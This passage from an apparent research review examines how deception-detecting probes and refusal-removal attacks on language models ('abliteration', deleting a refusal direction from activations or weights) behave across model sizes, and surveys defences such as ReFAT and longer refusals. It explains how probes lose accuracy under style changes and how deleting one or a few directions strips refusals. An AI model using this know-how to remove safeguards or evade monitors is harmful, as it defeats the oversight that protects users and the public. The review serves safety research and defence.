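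When the models were then told to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a formal academic, the probes' mean AUROC fell to 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and, at 27B, 0.485, which is no better than guessing. The study's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probes had learned.

Including four of the styles in the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The study concludes that the decline with size came entirely from narrow training data.

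The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because the 27B probe also moved from layer 27 to layer 34. At the new layer, a probe without the varied training already scored about 0.92 on the same four styles, so most of the recovery from 0.485 did not require the extra styles. Varied training still reduced the probe's error from 0.079 to 0.017.

The two experiments may differ in more than the layer. At 4B, the probe without varied training averaged 0.759 across the eight styles in the first experiment but about 0.91 in the second. In the second experiment, the 4B and 27B probes did about equally well both with and without varied training, so there is little reason to think deception is harder to detect in the larger model. Together, the experiments give good reason to test a probe's layer on more than one kind of text.

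### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

The Gemma probes' near-perfect scores on ordinary text are also weak evidence that they detect lies. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but its answer still contained the correct fact. Probes that detected lies should have scored worse on these examples, but the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for both successful and failed lies, in both models tested (4B and 27B).

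The probes therefore seem to detect that the model has been instructed to deceive, whatever it goes on to say. They could still help to monitor for bad intentions, but an operator cannot use them to determine whether a particular answer is false. They may also fail when a model deceives without being instructed to.

FIBS partly guards against this problem. Its agents also receive their hidden task as an instruction, but the benchmark counts their steps as harmless until they begin work on it. A probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps.

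A probe for one kind of deception may not detect another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also trained probes on deception during role-play and on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs, then tested each probe on the other kinds. Even after retraining at the best layer for the new kind, the average AUROC was below normal by 0.336 at 12B and 0.425 at 27B. One probe at 27B scored 0.298, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than false ones.

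The study's conclusion that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow rests on a comparison of only two sizes. Its results for transfer without retraining cover all four sizes, and average about 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B. That looks more like a drop in one model than a steady trend. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the study's separate analysis of layers gives higher averages for what should be the same tests (0.71 at 12B and 0.60 at 27B).

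Training probes on more varied data seems to reduce the problem. The FIBS probes were trained on 28 kinds of transcript, mostly simple and artificial, and still worked on long agent runs unlike most of their training data. The two studies used different models and probe designs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the variety of the data.

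## Removing refusal by deleting one direction, across model sizes

Deleting a single direction can remove much of a chat model's refusal without any training, and it has worked on models with 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. There is little evidence that it works better in larger models. In a comparison of three Llama models, attack success was highest in the largest, but that model also got the most attempts. A study of 24 models concluded that susceptibility does not depend on size, although its classifications suggest that small models lose their refusals more often.

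### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used a small set of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of instruction. Deleting this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, which shows that refusal usually depends on it. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, so the direction is also enough to produce refusal. Deletion left most of the models' other behaviour intact.

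Deleting one direction can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests even if other directions also contribute to refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of its projections onto two directions is above 5, and a typical harmful request scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second. Deleting the first direction lowers the sum from 6 to 2, so the model answers. But a request that scores 4 and 6 is still refused, because the remaining sum is 6. Joad and colleagues found something like this in real models, where different kinds of refusal share a core set of features and each kind also has features of its own.

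Results from the 13 models show that deletion works across a wide range of sizes. Whether it gets easier with size is a separate question, which depends on how much refusal remains after the edit and how much the edit harms the model's other abilities.

### What deletion costs at different sizes

Deletion is cheap if it needs few labelled examples, little computation and little loss of capability.

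Removing refusal by deleting one direction already takes very few examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for each of its models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) used only 125 prompts in total for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

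Wu and Wei showed that a good probe needs fewer labels in a larger model. There is no equivalent result for deletion, because the studies that compare model sizes did not vary the number of examples. A rough calculation shows when the number should fall. With n prompts of each kind, chance differences between prompts tilt the estimated direction away from the one that unlimited prompts would give. The cosine similarity between the two is approximately:

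cosine ≈ √(n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR))

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability. If SNR is 1/32, then 32 prompts of each kind give a cosine similarity of 0.71 and 128 give 0.89. If a larger model had twice the SNR, 64 prompts would be enough for 0.89.

The number of examples an attacker needs therefore falls with model size only if SNR rises, and a lower probe error does not guarantee that SNR has risen. In the earlier example with two coordinates, halving the noise on the quieter one nearly doubled the best probe's d′. It would barely change SNR, because almost all the variance is in the other coordinate, so an attacker would need almost as many examples as before.

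Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so computation increases with model size. Recording the activations for 256 prompts of 50 tokens each would take about 180 trillion operations in a 7B model and ten times as many in a 70B model. Larger models also need more memory, and Kimi K2's parameters alone take up more than a terabyte.

Most of the compute goes to testing candidate edits, since the model has to generate answers after each one. The number of candidates needed does not seem to grow with model size. Kuo and colleagues found that 20 randomly chosen edits achieved on average 64% of the full search's success in their 1B models and 66% in their 8B models. The total compute is still modest. Hadetskyi and colleagues needed about 600 GPU-hours for 24 models, an average of 25 per model.

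Deleting the refusal direction usually reduces capability only slightly at every model size, at least on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Hadetskyi and colleagues found the largest drop, 2.8 percentage points, in the 671B model DeepSeek-V3. No other model changed by more than 0.6 points. Some of these models also kept nearly all their refusals, so it is unsurprising that their scores barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, which lost most of its refusals, Kuo and colleagues measured a fall from 68% to 67%.

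The loss can be much larger. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that one version of the edit lowered the average score across several benchmarks by 8 points for OLMo-2-32B and 21 points for Gemma-4-31B. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal with this kind of edit. These are individual cases in models of similar size, so we can't infer a trend with size from them.

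### Three sizes of Llama

Kuo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. They edited the 1B, 3B and 8B chat versions of Llama and measured attack success on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests.

They also tested versions of each model with two added defences, both designed to stop attackers from removing refusal by fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data damages its general abilities. Neither was designed to resist deletion of the refusal direction. The table shows attack success before and after deletion.

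| Model | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 15% → 68% | 5% → 38% | 4% → 16% |
| Llama 3B | 16% → 59% | 3% → 41% | 6% → 22% |
| Llama 8B | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

Attack success after deletion was highest in the 8B model in all three columns, but without an added defence it was lower at 3B than at 1B. The 8B model is from Llama 3.1 and the smaller two are from Llama 3.2, so any difference in training between the releases could look like an effect of size.

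The scoring method also favours the 8B model. The researchers tried many edits on each model and counted a request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. The number of edits grew with the number of layers, from 48 for the 1B model to 84 for the 3B and 96 for the 8B. If each edit had an independent 2% chance of working on a given request, the 1B model would score 62% and the 8B model 86%, despite being equally vulnerable. Real edits to the same model are not independent, so the true distortion is probably smaller, but these figures are surprisingly close to the measured 68% and 85%.

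Kuo and colleagues made a fairer comparison of the defended versions by giving every model 20 randomly chosen edits. With SEAM, attack success on BeaverTails was 28% at 1B, 19% at 3B and 39% at 8B. Attack success was therefore 11 points higher at 8B than at 1B, compared with 30 points higher in the full search from the same experiment. With TAR, the figures were 7%, 13% and 19%. The 8B model was also the most vulnerable on two other benchmarks, so the unequal number of attempts in the full search does not explain the whole difference.

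Model size makes little difference when the attacker both deletes the direction and writes the first words of the model's reply. Without an added defence, this combined attack succeeded 80% of the time at 1B, 89% at 3B and 86% at 8B. The smaller models may therefore have been no better protected than the larger ones, even though deletion alone worked less well on them.

The figures for the defended models are uncertain, because the paper reports different values for what seem to be the same tests. For the 1B model with SEAM, attack success on BeaverTails after deletion is 23%, 38% or 43%, depending on the table. For the 8B model with TAR, it is 33% or 77% on HarmBench. TAR also seems to make the model much less capable in general, since the 8B model scored 47% on MMLU with it and 68% without.

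TAR's results also bear on whether clearer representations help attackers. The researchers plotted the activations of edited models after the models had begun to answer. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart with TAR, then with SEAM, and closest together without an added defence. The most resistant models therefore had the clearest separation, the opposite of what the strong dual-use claim predicts. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covers three models and was made by eye on a two-dimensional plot.

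### Twenty-four models up to a trillion parameters

Hadetskyi and colleagues studied a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They work at Cracken AI, a company that wants models for authorised offensive security work, and they aimed to remove refusals about cybersecurity while keeping other refusals. They therefore computed the direction from cybersecurity prompts. They applied the same procedure to the same share of each model's layers and counted refusals on 360 harmful requests of several kinds.

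The results varied widely between models of similar size. Refusals fell by 39 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1 point in Qwen3-14B. They fell by 23 points in Kimi K2 and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large. The researchers conclude that susceptibility depends on the individual model, not its size.

But their own classification shows a pattern when the models are sorted by size:

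| Total parameters | Highly susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 to 40 billion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 70 billion or more | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the eight smallest models were highly susceptible, compared with two of the eight largest. The three Llama models showed the opposite trend. The categories are not exact (the paper describes GLM-4.7 as fully resistant in one place and partly susceptible in another), but reclassifying one or two models would not remove the pattern.

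These results do not show that size protects a model. Six of the eight largest models are mixtures of experts, compared with one of the eight smallest, and the researchers found that this architecture was more resistant on average. They also used one fixed procedure, so "resistant" means only that this procedure failed. They acknowledge that other methods can remove refusal from models they classed as resistant, including Mistral-Large.

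The safety training method was the best predictor of a model's susceptibility. Refusals typically fell by about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation, but the reported drop was only 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

This finding is weaker than it seems, because only one of the listed training methods was used by more than one developer. All the GRPO models, for example, are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The difference between methods could therefore come from something else the developers do differently. The GRPO range also conflicts with the 39-point drop in Qwen3-8B, which is a GRPO model.

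*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that training matters, because it compares versions of SmolLM2 that all have 1.7 billion parameters but saw different safety data during pretraining. A version trained on filtered text and on unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones lost many of its refusals after the refusal direction was deleted. Adding labels for harmful text or examples of refusal reduced the loss, and the version with all of these lost the least. The test used only 50 harmful prompts, but it shows that safety training can make a large difference to how many refusals remain after deletion in models of the same size.

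Agnihotri and colleagues also found that deleting the direction did not reduce refusal in the Qwen3 model they tested. Given the large drop in Qwen3-8B, this suggests that the specific model and the details of the edit can matter more than the model family.

The measured effect also depends on the test requests. Deletion reduced Kimi K2's refusal rate on cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on the security company's own test set, but only from 88% to 51% on the public benchmark. The researchers note that edited models comply most readily with requests similar to those used to compute the direction. If deletion seems to remove refusal more completely from one model than from another, the reason may be that the first model's direction was computed from requests more like those in the test.

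### Older and newer releases of similar size

If training matters more than size, newer models might resist deletion even when they are no larger. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models. Four pairs had between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and the fifth compared Qwen2.5-7B with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Young gave every model the same number of attempts and measured how many of 972 new harmful prompts each still refused. The table averages results across three ways of deleting directions, or four for the smallest pair.

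| Older → newer model | Refusal before deletion | Refusal after deletion | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | +11 points |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | +5 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | +37 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | +17 |

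Only the OLMo increase is clearly larger than chance variation under both methods of modelling that variation. When Young repeated the search for the smallest pair, the refusal left in the same model varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 17-point increase in that pair was distinguishable from this variation under only one of the two methods.

Some of the other differences existed before deletion. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than the older one before deletion and slightly less afterwards, so deletion removed more refusal from the newer model. The Gemma increase came entirely from Young's own collection of requests for malicious code, where the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one, while on the public test sets it kept 7 points less.

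Both OLMo models have 32 billion parameters, so their 37-point difference cannot come from size. That difference is larger than the 26-point range across the three Llama models without added defences. Some of it could come from architecture, because the OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can let part of a deleted direction back in. But when Young corrected one of the methods for this, the newer OLMo model still kept 57 points more refusal than the older one under that method.

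The newer OLMo model was resistant to deleting directions, but not to removing refusal in general. Young also used a method that optimises changes to the weights without using a direction, and it left refusal rates of 13% in the older OLMo model and 11% in the newer one. In each of the five newer models, the most effective edit of any kind left a refusal rate between 1% and 18%.

Young's data also cover two sizes from the same generation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Across the three methods used on both, the average refusal rate after deletion was 16% for the 7B model and 31% for the 32B model, which suggests that deletion works less well in the larger one. But the most effective of the three left a refusal rate of 12% at 7B and only 4% at 32B. An attacker can choose the best method for each model, so the average may understate how vulnerable the larger model is. With only two models and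 so much variation between runs, neither result is strong evidence of a trend.

The fixed number of attempts limits all these comparisons. A model that keeps its refusals after 100 attempts may lose them after 1,000, and larger models with more layers may need a longer search. Young compared the edited models with eight versions that others had already published, and four of those refused less than the study's best version of the same model. The refusal left after a fixed search therefore doesn't measure the most that an attacker could remove.

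### How judges affect the results

These studies also measure success differently, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Kuo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful, Young used one to judge whether each answer was a refusal, and Hadetskyi and colleagues searched for 31 typical refusal phrases. An answer can avoid those phrases without helping, or include a disclaimer and then help.

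Phrase matching is least reliable on edited models. Young measured its agreement with the language-model judge using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the main study, kappa was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for edited ones. When phrase matching covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods found almost the same amount of refusal on average, but they differed by 7 points for a typical edited model. A 7-point difference is enough to change the ranking of models with similar results, but too small to explain the largest differences.

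Language-model judges can also disagree. In Kuo and colleagues' main experiment, deletion succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests to the 8B model with TAR, compared with 85% without an added defence. In a separate experiment with a different judge and a different sample of BeaverTails, the figures were 83% and 99%. TAR looks like a strong defence in the first experiment and a weak one in the second, though the experiments may differ in other ways.

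Human ratings would help settle such disagreements. Agnihotri and colleagues had people label the answers of 20 original and edited models to ten prompts. ChatGPT-5's judgements correlated with the human labels at 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for phrase matching. This is a useful check, but ten prompts are too few to estimate either method's accuracy precisely.

### Compliance without competence

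Even a perfect measure of refusal would not show how much an edited model helps an attacker, because the model can agree to a request and then answer it badly. In an experiment Young cites, deleting a direction mostly affected the model's willingness to answer. It raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Model size affects how competently a model carries out harmful requests more than how easily its refusals can be removed. In another study that Young cites, code models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Removing the same amount of refusal can therefore be more dangerous in a larger model, even if it is no easier to do.

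## How many directions refusal occupies in larger models

Larger models seem to represent refusal in at least as many directions as smaller ones. In the Qwen3 family, deleting one direction removed most refusals from the smallest model tested and almost none from the largest. Refusal may occupy more directions in the larger models, but the deleted direction could also have been a poor estimate, or the models' written reasoning could have brought the refusal back.

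### One direction, a subspace or a cone

On the simplest account, refusal occupies a single direction, and deleting that direction makes the model comply. On two other accounts, refusal occupies several directions, but the two have opposite implications for an attacker.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 1 on either of two perpendicular directions. Some harmful requests score 4 on the first direction and 0 on the second, and others score 0 on the first and 4 on the second. Deleting the first direction stops the model from refusing only the first group. Deleting the direction halfway between the two still leaves each request with a score of 2 on its original direction, so the model refuses them all. Refusal in this model occupies a two-dimensional subspace, and an attacker has to delete both directions to remove it.

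Now take the earlier example of a model that refuses when its two scores add up to more than 5, and let every harmful request score 4 on both. Deleting either direction lowers the total from 8 to 4, so the model answers. Deleting any mixture of the two with positive weights also works. With N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, these mixtures form a cone:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative

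Refusal has two dimensions in this example too, but the attacker needs to delete only one direction and has endless choices.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) call this structure a concept cone. They looked for cones in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by starting from random directions and adjusting them with gradient descent. Deleting a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and deleted them one at a time.

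The researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the sampled directions failed as the dimension rose. Success fell faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, so they conclude that larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that longer activation vectors (5,120 entries at 14B, compared with 1,536 at 1.5B) allow more distinct refusal directions. But longer vectors also give the optimiser more numbers to adjust, so it may find more directions that work even though the model doesn't normally use them.

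### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If r and v are perpendicular, deleting v from an activation leaves its projection onto r unchanged:

r·(h − (h·v)v) = h·r − (h·v)(r·v) = h·r

This holds only at the layer where the deletion happens. A later layer may read v and write r in response, in which case deleting v earlier also weakens r. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found, on 128 harmful requests, that deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers. Two perpendicular directions can therefore be stages of the same process.

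The researchers then searched for directions that pass a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if deleting either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer. The researchers found several such directions. Deleting any one of them produced more harmful answers than deleting a random direction, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together raised attack success, which exceeded the difference-in-means result once four were deleted. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

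This is good evidence that refusal has more than one independent part. But Gemma 2 2B is a small model, so this can be true of small models too.

### The Qwen3 size series

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested how many directions an attacker has to delete in Qwen3 models of four sizes. His method fits a nonlinear classifier to activations from harmful and harmless prompts, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. It ranks these directions by an importance μ and edits the weights:

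W ← W − Σ (μᵢ/μ₁) vᵢvᵢᵀW

The edit deletes the first direction completely and the others only partly, to limit damage to the model. The table shows attack success on HarmBench.

| Model | No edit | One difference-in-means direction | One direction, Winninger's method | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
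| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that larger models encode refusal in higher-dimensional subspaces. The 8B results fit this well, since editing three directions raises attack success much more than editing one. At 14B, even five directions raise it only to 19%. Refusal could have many more dimensions in that model, or the method could be failing for another reason. The edits also lowered the 14B model's MMLU score. Winninger cannot explain this drop, which may point to a limitation of the method.

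As a control, he deleted random directions. Deleting up to ten did not change the refusal rate of the 8B and 14B models, so the drop in refusal at 8B does not come from general disturbance to the model. In the 1.7B model, however, random deletions raised attack success from 22% to 45%. Part of the apparent trend with size may therefore arise because any edit easily weakens refusal in the smallest model.

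Deleting one difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 65% in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 7% in Qwen3 8B. The two models are almost the same size, so most of that gap must come from something else, such as their training or the fact that Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answer.

Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem. He used two language models as judges, which agreed 84% of the time, and he notes that changing a judge's instructions can change the scores. People also find some answers hard to classify, such as bomb-making instructions whose main ingredient is soap. An edit can also change the style of a refusal without removing it. When *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) deleted a group of refusal features late in Gemma 2 9B, refusals beginning "I cannot" turned into impersonal warnings about danger. These problems make small differences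 unreliable, but they probably can't explain a fall from 80% to 6%.

### Several directions, one effect

Joad and colleagues found eleven refusal directions, but that count can mislead because all eleven had much the same effect on how often the model refused. They differed in the style of refusal they produced. For example, one led the model to stress that it was not human, while others led it to cite the law or the risk of harm. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, not whether it does. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, where they think more redundant circuitry could separate the directions' effects.

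*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behaviour's dimension as the number of directions at which control over the behaviour stops improving, both when adding the directions and when deleting them. For safety refusals in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the dimension was one. Different ways of computing the direction often worked about equally well.

However, deleting five directions was not enough to control refusals unrelated to safety. To produce these refusals, the researchers told each model to refuse everything and then asked it harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Deletion had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but made the text incoherent.

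This shows that the measured number of dimensions depends on the context, but it doesn't show that general refusal has more than five. The researchers computed the general directions from completed refusals and answers, so those directions may represent the wording of a reply rather than the decision to refuse.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting one shared direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The directions for mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence, varied with the task. The average of these directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the direction for harmful requests.

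Training data may also affect how many directions refusal occupies. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied OLMo-2 1B and linked its low-dimensional refusal to training examples that open in the same few ways. In the experiments, more varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to delete. The number of directions can therefore differ between models of the same size because of how developers taught them to refuse.

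### Other reasons why one direction might fail

If deleting one direction doesn't stop a model from refusing, refusal may occupy several dimensions, or the estimate of the direction may be inaccurate. Suppose a single direction r carries all of refusal, and the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it. Deleting the estimated direction removes 0.7² = 49% of the refusal signal. Deleting four more directions, perpendicular to the estimate and to each other, removes another 4 × 0.3² = 36% if each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with r. Attack success would rise with the number of directions deleted, even though refusal has only one dimension.

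Some of Winninger's results fit this explanation. Deleting the later directions without the first was much less effective. When he added the directions to Qwen3 8B one at a time, the first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some refusals before the output became nonsense, and the rest had little or no effect. By Wollschläger and colleagues' standard, most of these would not count as refusal directions.

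Winninger also chose which layers to edit by how accurately his classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts at each one. The earlier steering results showed that this accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work. In his defence, no method of finding a single direction did well at 8B. A direction trained with the gradient method reached 23%, three times the result for the difference in means. He lacked the computing power to try that method at 14B. However, Hadetskyi and colleagues measured a 39-point drop in refusal phrases in the same model, which suggests that one direction can have a larger effect.

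Joad and colleagues give a striking example of how much the estimate matters. In Gemma 2 9B, no direction computed from one kind of refusal turned more than 14% of refusals into answers. A single direction computed from a mix of all eleven kinds turned 81%. (The main safety direction scored only 1.8% in this test, which is hard to square with the same paper's finding that deleting it removes most safety refusals, so the exact figures may not be reliable.)

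#### Self-repair

A model can also keep refusing after a deletion because its later layers compensate for what was removed, which researchers call self-repair. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They broke activations into many small features and searched for sets whose deletion made the model answer harmful requests. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they found were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When they left the inactive features out of the deletion, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 out of 861. They infer that deleting the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal.

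Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler mechanism, in which the compensating parts are already at work before the deletion. They varied the strength λ of an important signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed) and measured how much a later part of the network contributed to the model's answer:

contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later part opposes the signal. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1, it contributes −0.5 normally and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like a special response to losing the signal. Of the 81 parts tested in four models, 52 showed this pattern and another 16 reinforced the signal. The task was to judge statements true or false, so it is unknown whether refusal works the same way.

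If an attacker deletes r at every layer, later layers cannot write it back, so any self-repair has to use a different direction. Refusal then occupies more than one dimension in practice, so self-repair and multiple dimensions are not always competing explanations. The model can restore r only if the edit leaves some layers alone. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), deleting a refusal direction at one layer lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −4.1, while deleting it at every layer lowered them to −12.6. Winninger selected which layers to edit, so the unedited layers may have restored some of the signal.

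There is no evidence yet that self-repair gets stronger with size. Young points out that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusals after the same edit, but did not measure self-repair.

#### Reasoning that rebuilds the refusal

Qwen3 models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Winninger computed his directions at the end of the prompt, before this reasoning starts, although such models seem to trigger refusal only just before the visible answer. The relevant direction may also change during the reasoning. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) examined a GLM model and found the best direction for removing refusal in layer 19 at the end of the prompt when reasoning was off, and in layer 29 at the token that closes the reasoning when it was on.

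Deletion also does not erase any refusal already written into the reasoning, which could explain much of the gap between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. It explains less of the trend within Qwen3, because the 1.7B and 4B models can reason too, and deleting one direction worked far better on them. To account for that trend, reasoning would have to restore refusal more effectively in the larger models. Repeating the experiment at all four sizes with reasoning switched off would test this.

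### Whether larger models hold refusal more compactly

None of these studies found that refusal occupies fewer directions as models grow, approaching one, as the strong dual-use claim predicts. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, refusal appears to occupy more dimensions in larger models, although neither trend is firmly established.

Refusal can still depend on a single direction in larger models. When Lee and colleagues deleted one direction at every layer in chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 2–6%. Deleting a random direction had no effect. Arditi and colleagues had already removed refusal using one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The 6% attack success rate in Qwen3 14B is therefore not typical of models that size.

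Models of similar size also differ in redundancy, meaning that several parts of a network can each produce refusal. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) deleted a refusal direction from the outputs of selected attention and MLP parts in four models (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*). Deleting it from between 28% and 48% of the parts before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce at least 88% of the full effect.

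They then deleted the direction only from the parts they had left out. Attack success was close to zero in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, but 35% in Qwen3 4B and 18% in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. These results give little support to the possibility, which the researchers raise, that redundancy is a general property of larger models. Qwen3 4B is about the same size as Phi-4-mini but showed more redundancy than the much larger Mistral model.

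A larger model would not necessarily be harder to attack if its refusal occupied more dimensions. If the refusal directions form a cone, an attacker has more single directions to choose from. If they form a subspace that the attacker has to delete in full, the extra work may still be small. In Qwen3 8B, one difference-in-means direction gave only 7% attack success, while Winninger's five directions gave 73% with no loss on MMLU. His method found them in seconds on a laptop.

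## Keeping harm readable while making refusal harder to remove

Clear representations of harm help a developer most when nobody else has the model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can delete the refusal direction and run the model without a monitor. Several training methods make refusal harder to delete, at least with simple attacks. The main tests of these methods measure how the model behaves, but give little evidence of how well a probe can still detect harm.

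### Who controls the running model

When a company keeps a model's weights private, it can run a probe on every request, but outside users can't read or change the activations. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, list other controls that only a host has, such as input filters, limits on how fast users can send requests, and the power to withdraw access. Better probes therefore help the host with almost no downside, because outsiders can't use the same representations to remove refusal.

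With open weights, a monitoring probe protects only the copies whose operators choose to run it. The probe is separate from the model, so someone who downloads the model to misuse it can leave out even an accurate probe. The same person can use free tools that automate deleting the refusal direction from the weights, then share the edited model, which the developer cannot recall.

Who controls the running copy of a model matters more than the model's licence. A company that serves an open-weight model to its own customers can monitor those customers just as a closed model's developer can. Labunets points out that attackers can obtain closed weights through theft or an insider, so developers of closed models also have some reason to make refusal hard to remove.

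### What a defence has to achieve

Monitoring harm and deleting refusal depend on different properties, so training could in principle keep harm easy to read while spreading refusal over more directions or reducing the effect of deleting any one of them. Two earlier results are encouraging. Probes could usually still rank harmful requests above harmless ones after fine-tuning had removed refusal, and among Kuo and colleagues' Llama models, those that best resisted deletion seemed to separate the two kinds of request most clearly.

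A full test would attack a defended model, then measure how often it still refuses and how well a probe still detects harm. For the methods below, the evidence on refusal is much better than the evidence on harm detection.

### Training with the refusal direction deleted

The most direct defence is to carry out the attack during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that many jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction, and that deleting this direction is close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. Their method, ReFAT, deletes the direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It takes much less computation than other kinds of adversarial training, and the researchers report that it made three models more robust to a wide range of attacks.

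ART, from Kuo and colleagues, and DeepRefusal also train models to keep refusing after a direction computed from mean activations is removed. All three methods aim to reduce the direction's causal effect on refusal. According to Brugere and colleagues, they leave harmful and harmless activations separable, which helps a monitor. But it also means that an attacker can compute a new direction from the defended model, perhaps using other prompts or another layer.

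For example, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on two perpendicular directions, while harmful ones score 6 on the first and 0 on the second. Training with the first direction deleted could lead the model to use the second as well, so that harmful prompts score 6 on both. Deleting only the first direction would then no longer stop the refusal. But the difference in means would now point halfway between the two directions, and deleting it would set both scores to 0.

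The second direction helps only if different requests use different directions. If they do, deleting the direction halfway between the two leaves each request with half its score, as in the earlier example of a two-dimensional subspace.

### Longer refusals

Changing how a model words its refusals may spread out the internal signal for refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate this signal and make it easy to find. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, then explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

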